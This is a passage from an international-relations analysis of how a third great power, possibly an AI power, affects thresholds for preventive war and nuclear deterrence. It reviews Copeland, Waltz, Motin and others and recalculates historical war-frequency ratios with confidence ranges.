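Suppose again that T has 80, but that the winner can take over chips, models and engineers worth 50. The winner then needs only 30 survivors to match T, so the threshold falls from 128 to 104. If the prize is worth 80 or more, the threshold falls to 100, as in a world of two powers. If it is worth several hundred, T would be too weak to resist the winner.

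T would then gain nothing by waiting and might join the victim as soon as war seemed likely, which would raise the threshold to 180. This agrees with Wagner's (2004) *Bargaining, War, and Alliances*, which extends the theory of bargaining and war to three states and finds that if states balance at all, they do so to reduce the risk from possible future shifts in military capabilities. One state gaining a decisive advantage would be among the largest such shifts.

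There are reasons to doubt that T would act in time. It would have to recognise the danger, and the United States and China already find it hard to judge each other's progress. Its government might also hope that the victim would manage without help. If the attack were a cyber operation lasting a few days, T could still be debating what to do when the outcome was settled, and it would then have no effect on the threshold for major war.

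T might even join the attacker in the hope of better treatment. That would be risky, because an attacker with a decisive advantage would no longer need to keep its promises. But small states have often taken that risk when they thought they could not change the outcome.

A decisive advantage would therefore push T's effect towards one of two extremes. With T at 80, the threshold would be close to 180 if the declining state expected T to fight from the start, and close to 100 if it expected T to be too slow or too frightened to fight. The intermediate threshold of 128, which doesn't depend on T's courage or foresight, would no longer apply. To deter this kind of war, a third power would have to keep forces ready to act within days and make clear in advance that it would not stay neutral.

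The advantage could also come from a laboratory breakthrough, without any war. T would then have as much reason as the declining state to sabotage the leader's project, which is what the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts. The threat of sabotage by T could discourage a bid for dominance, but T would also be another government that might misread the evidence and attack by mistake.

### What is left under nuclear deterrence

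This arithmetic does not apply directly to a war between two states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threshold for deliberate war between them is already too high to be met, so a third AI power would make no difference by raising it.

A third power would matter more if AI weakened nuclear deterrence. A government that thought it could destroy its rival's arsenal would have to consider what a third nuclear power would do. If it expected that power to retaliate on the victim's behalf, it would have to disarm both at once. With a 90% chance of success against each, and assuming independent outcomes, its chance of disarming both would be 81%. With a 50% chance against each, it would be 25%. The third arsenal would thus provide some protection against the kind of breakthrough China has most reason to fear.

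A third power offers weak insurance against a disarming strike if it only wants to protect itself. France might not risk Paris to avenge Beijing. Even so, the attacker would have to keep enough weapons to deter France. A state with 1,500 usable warheads that aimed two at each of 300 missile silos would use 600 before it dealt with submarines or mobile launchers. Motin expects each of three nuclear powers to build more weapons for this reason. He also expects arms control to be harder, because an agreement has to satisfy three governments and each must trust the other two to comply. A third AI power with nuclear weapons could therefore make a disarming strike less attractive while speeding up the arms race.

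A stronger third power could do harm in a crisis. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, examines a third party that promises to support a smaller state against an adversary. The adversary can learn something from the promise only if it is risky, meaning that it emboldens the smaller state more than it deters the adversary. Otherwise the third party could make the promise whether or not it meant to fight. The third party must therefore be strong, but beyond some point more power makes credible signals impossible and can make war more likely.

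Trager mentions the relationship between China, Taiwan and the United States as a current example. A new AI power that took an interest in Taiwan would complicate that relationship. Beijing would have to interpret promises from two outside powers, and Taipei might take more risks if it believed both. If the newcomer then stayed out, China and the United States could reach the brink of war because one of them had mistakenly counted on its help or feared that it would help the other side.

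The expected behaviour of other states seems to affect decisions to fight in the nuclear age. Ruggiero estimates that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support. This estimate comes from a statistical model and concerns a war over Taiwan rather than an all-out war between great powers, but a war over Taiwan is one of the likelier ways for an all-out war to begin. A third AI power could prevent a major war by making it clear that China or the United States would fight alone, without changing what either country would need to win.

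## How often two, three and many great powers have gone to war

Copeland tests his theory on thirteen major wars or crises from ten periods between ancient Greece and the Cold War, and finds that a state that feared decline began each one. Three were wars fought before nuclear weapons existed, in systems with two roughly equal great powers: Sparta against Athens, Carthage against Rome, and France against the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. Six more wars broke out among several powers between 1600 and 1945, and in five of those the state that began the war had marked military superiority. The exception was the Seven Years War, when Prussia, the smallest of the great powers, invaded Saxony in 1756 because it expected Austria and Russia to attack the following year. The other cases, including the Cuban missile crisis, come from the Cold War.

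The nine wars fit the two thresholds well, but nine is a small number. Even if superiority were unrelated to the number of powers, all five superior attackers would fall among the six multipolar wars about 5% of the time by chance.

Copeland's list also contains only wars and grave crises, so it can show that declining states start major wars, but not how often they do so. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, and the Soviet Union gave up its hold on Eastern Europe in 1989 without fighting. The theory can explain both cases, since Britain was not much stronger than its several rivals and the Soviet Union's rival had nuclear weapons. A proper test would still need a list of every deep decline, including those that led to neither war nor grave crisis.

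Fear of decline may also be common in large wars but seldom cause one on its own. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, concludes that it leads to war only alongside existing hostility or a conflict of interests. His clearest example of an attack caused almost entirely by this fear is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was a single air raid. Even then, he thinks Israel would probably have held back under a different prime minister, or if the reactor had been Egyptian.

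It is often hard to say who began a major war. Kim and Morrow point out that the largest wars started small and grew as other powers joined. The Thirty Years War began with a Bohemian revolt against Austria, the First World War with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Second with a war between Germany and Poland. They think no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. If they are right, few of the attackers on Copeland's list deliberately chose a major war, and their superiority at the time matters less than it seems. The objection is weaker for 1914. Levy reports that some historians think Germany wanted a war with Russia and France, and that the only thing it failed to foresee was Britain's entry.

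### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that a world with two great powers is safer than a world with many. Each of the two knows where the danger lies and that nobody else will deal with it. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss Korea as a distant country that Americans knew nothing about, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938.

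Two dominant powers also depend less on their allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because without that ally it would have stood alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could refuse to support Britain and France's attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and could put financial pressure on Britain, because both countries needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs. Waltz adds that the superpowers had fewer economic quarrels than Europe's earlier great powers because they were so large and traded so little with each other.

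When there are many great powers, governments typically err by miscalculating, as Germany's leaders did before each world war when they hoped that their opponents would not unite. The typical mistake between two powers is overreaction, which Waltz considers the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps brings limited wars.

Waltz gives a good reason to expect fewer wars that begin by mistake under bipolarity. But the declining state in Copeland's theory does not go to war by mistake, and bipolarity makes it clear exactly whom that state must defeat. Overreaction may also be more dangerous than Waltz allows, since the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in nuclear war.

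Waltz's main evidence is the Cold War, though he concedes that having two powers does not fully explain why it never became a full-scale war. Given how deeply the superpowers distrusted each other, he thinks one of their crises would probably have led to war in an earlier age, and he gives nuclear weapons much of the credit for preventing it. Peace has also outlasted the two-power system by 35 years, which suggests that something besides the number of powers has helped to keep it. Levy counts about one war between great powers per decade over the past five centuries, with fewer as time went on and arguably none after 1945.

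In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991), Hopf objects that Waltz relies on too few cases, namely the years before the two world wars and the Cold War. Hopf studies Europe between 1495 and 1559, when a system of several powers gave way to one of two, and finds the same level of instability before and after. He attributes it to the balance between offence and defence, which includes how easily a conqueror can turn captured resources into further strength. Manus Midlarsky replied in *Polarity and International Stability* (1993) that the effect of polarity depends on whether the things states want are scarce. If either is right, a count of powers is of little use unless we also know what they are competing for and how easily one can take it. Hopf's period also includes one of Copeland's three two-power wars, the sixteenth-century struggle between France and the Habsburgs.

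Some of the disagreement is about what "stable" means. Monteiro (2012), in *Unrest Assured*, notes that Waltz first called a system stable if it was both durable and peaceful, but later required only that it be durable, however often its members fought.

### Counting wars per century

Motin compares how often each kind of system has had "central wars", high-intensity conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. He uses three cases of three-power systems. Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon, the successors to Alexander the Great's empire, fought four such wars between 281 and 202 BC. In China, the kingdoms of Wei, Wu and Shu fought three between 214 and 264 AD, and three later states fought two more between 535 and 577.

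| Great powers | Central wars | Years covered | Years per war | Years per war, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | 174 | 19 | no figure |
| Two | about 29 | 1,015 | 35 | 31 |
| Many | 10 | 389 | 39 | 85 |

The 29 is inferred from the other figures, because Motin's article gives the length of the two-power periods and their average but no count of wars. The ten wars among many powers come from Levy's 1985 list, which Motin uses for 1556 to 1945.

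On these numbers three powers look about twice as warlike as either alternative. To see how much of that could be luck, treat each war as an independent event that might have broken out in any year. The ratio of the three-power rate to the two-power rate is

(9 / 174) ÷ (29 / 1,015) = 1.81

and an approximate 95% range comes from dividing and multiplying that ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/9 + 1/29)) = 2.11

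which gives 0.9 to 3.8. Three powers might therefore be almost four times as warlike as two, or slightly less so. Most of the uncertainty comes from the nine wars, since 1/9 is much larger than 1/29, and no amount of further research on two-power systems would remove it. Compared with many powers, the ratio is 2.0 and the range 0.8 to 5.0.

Waltz and Copeland disagree about the last two rows, where the result depends more on the choice of dataset than on chance. In the smaller dataset, two powers fight at 1.1 times the rate of many, but the range of 0.5 to 2.3 is too wide to show which fight more often. In the larger one, two powers fight almost three times as often as many, which would favour Copeland. Neither dataset favours Waltz, although the smaller one doesn't rule out his view. Motin reports the larger dataset's results only as averages, without the counts needed to calculate a range.

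The Cold War is weak evidence about whether two great powers fight less often than many, because a peaceful Cold War is nearly as likely at either rate. At one central war every 35 years, two powers would have about a 27% chance of avoiding one for the 46 years from 1945 to 1991. At the rate for many powers, the chance would be 31%. Allowing for the effect of nuclear weapons would weaken the evidence further.

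### What counts as one war

The calculation assumes that one war doesn't make the next more likely, but ancient history gives little support for that. Egypt and the Seleucids fought their four wars largely over the same land, in Judaea, Lebanon and southern Syria, so the loser of one war often had a reason to start another. Related wars provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the true range is probably wider than 0.9 to 3.8.

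The wars are also hard to separate. Motin acknowledges that the Three Kingdoms fought almost continuously and that the whole period could count as a single conflict. Some of the nine wars don't meet Copeland's stricter definition, which requires every great power to take part. By Motin's account, Macedon stayed out of the first and fourth wars between Egypt and the Seleucids.

Other choices would raise the total. Motin leaves out the Chremonidean War of 267 to 261 BC, in which Egypt fought Macedon, because it did not seriously endanger either. He also ends the Mediterranean case in 202 BC, so he doesn't count the war that began just then, in which two of the three powers, Macedon and the Seleucids, tried to divide a collapsing Egypt between them. The table recalculates the comparison with two powers for each choice.

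| How to count the three-power wars | Wars in 174 years | Years per war | Ratio to the two-power rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 | 19 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| Add the two omitted wars | 11 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Only wars that all three powers fought in | 7 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Three Kingdoms as a single war | 7 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Both of the last two changes | 5 | 35 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.6 |

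Two defensible decisions can erase the difference in how often two and three great powers have gone to war, and two other defensible decisions can make it look statistically reliable. The two-power count needs the same scrutiny, which could change the ratios again.

Motin chose cases that differ in geography, culture and military technique, so that the number of powers would be the main thing they shared. But all three sets of rivals were also fragments of a broken empire, and he describes rulers who dreamed of restoring Alexander's realm or reunifying China. States that claim all of one another's territory have more to fight about than most, and that may explain their wars better than the number of powers does. China, Russia and the United States make no such claims on each other. They also have nuclear weapons, whereas all nine wars predate gunpowder.

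The second-ranked power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest none, a result Motin calls unexpected. If a system of three worked like Copeland's systems of several, the strongest power should have started most of them. Motin suggests that the second power attacks because it can hope to become dominant by defeating the first, and because it expects the weakest to stay clear of the strongest. So in these cases a third power did not guarantee the high threshold, though attackers then could expect to survive defeat more often than they could today.

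Some of the attackers weren't declining either. In 576 Northern Zhou, strengthened by years of reform, attacked Northern Qi, which bad leadership had weakened, and destroyed it within a year. Wei built up its economy and waited for decades before it conquered Shu, which by then had about a fifth as many soldiers as Wei. Both waited, as Copeland would expect of rising states, but then attacked because their victims had become weak, with no sign that they feared their own decline. These wars were closer to plain conquest than to preventive war, and none of Copeland's thirteen cases resembles them.

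### Recoding the 1930s

Scholars can't count wars by the number of poles until they agree on which states were poles. Levy observes that writers on the balance of power usually think of power as armies on the European continent, while writers on hegemony mostly think of it as finance, trade and naval strength. Nineteenth-century Britain was one power among several by the first standard and far ahead of every other state by the second.

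Even scholars who focus mainly on military power disagree about the distribution of power in the decade before the Second World War. Copeland counts several powers and considers Germany markedly superior to each of the others. Schweller counts only Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as poles after 1936. Motin calls this far-fetched, because Schweller's own figures for 1940 put France among the leading military powers. Citing the political scientist Barry Posen, he adds that the German army had no apparent edge over the French even on the eve of the war. Motin makes this point against Schweller, but it is a stronger objection to Copeland's claim that Germany was markedly superior.

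| Reading of the 1930s | Multipolar wars begun by a superior state | Chance of so neat a split by luck | Years per war, three powers | Years per war, many powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several powers, Germany well ahead | 5 of 6 | 5% | 19 | 39 |
| Several powers, Germany level with France | 4 of 6 | 12% | 19 | 39 |
| Three powers after 1936 | 4 of 5 | 7% | 18 | 42 |

The third column repeats the earlier calculation, which assigns the superior attackers at random among the two-power and multipolar wars. If Germany had no clear lead in 1939, the Second World War is an exception, like the Seven Years War, and the chance of getting Copeland's pattern by luck more than doubles. Motin's rates hardly change, because he averages more wars.

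Copeland could reply that Posen's comparison must have missed something, because Germany conquered France in six weeks. But much of that victory came from a daring plan and French mistakes, which no German general could have counted on when Germany invaded Poland. The theory depends on how strong German leaders thought they were, and people can disagree widely about that even when armies are equal in size.

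Schweller's reading would even move the date of the attack from 1939 to 1941. Britain and France would not be poles, so the war would become a major one only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and then declared war on the United States. By then Germany controlled most of Europe's industry and had beaten every army it had fought. But its two new enemies could eventually raise far larger forces, so whether Germany counts as superior depends on whether one compares the armies of June 1941 or those of 1944.
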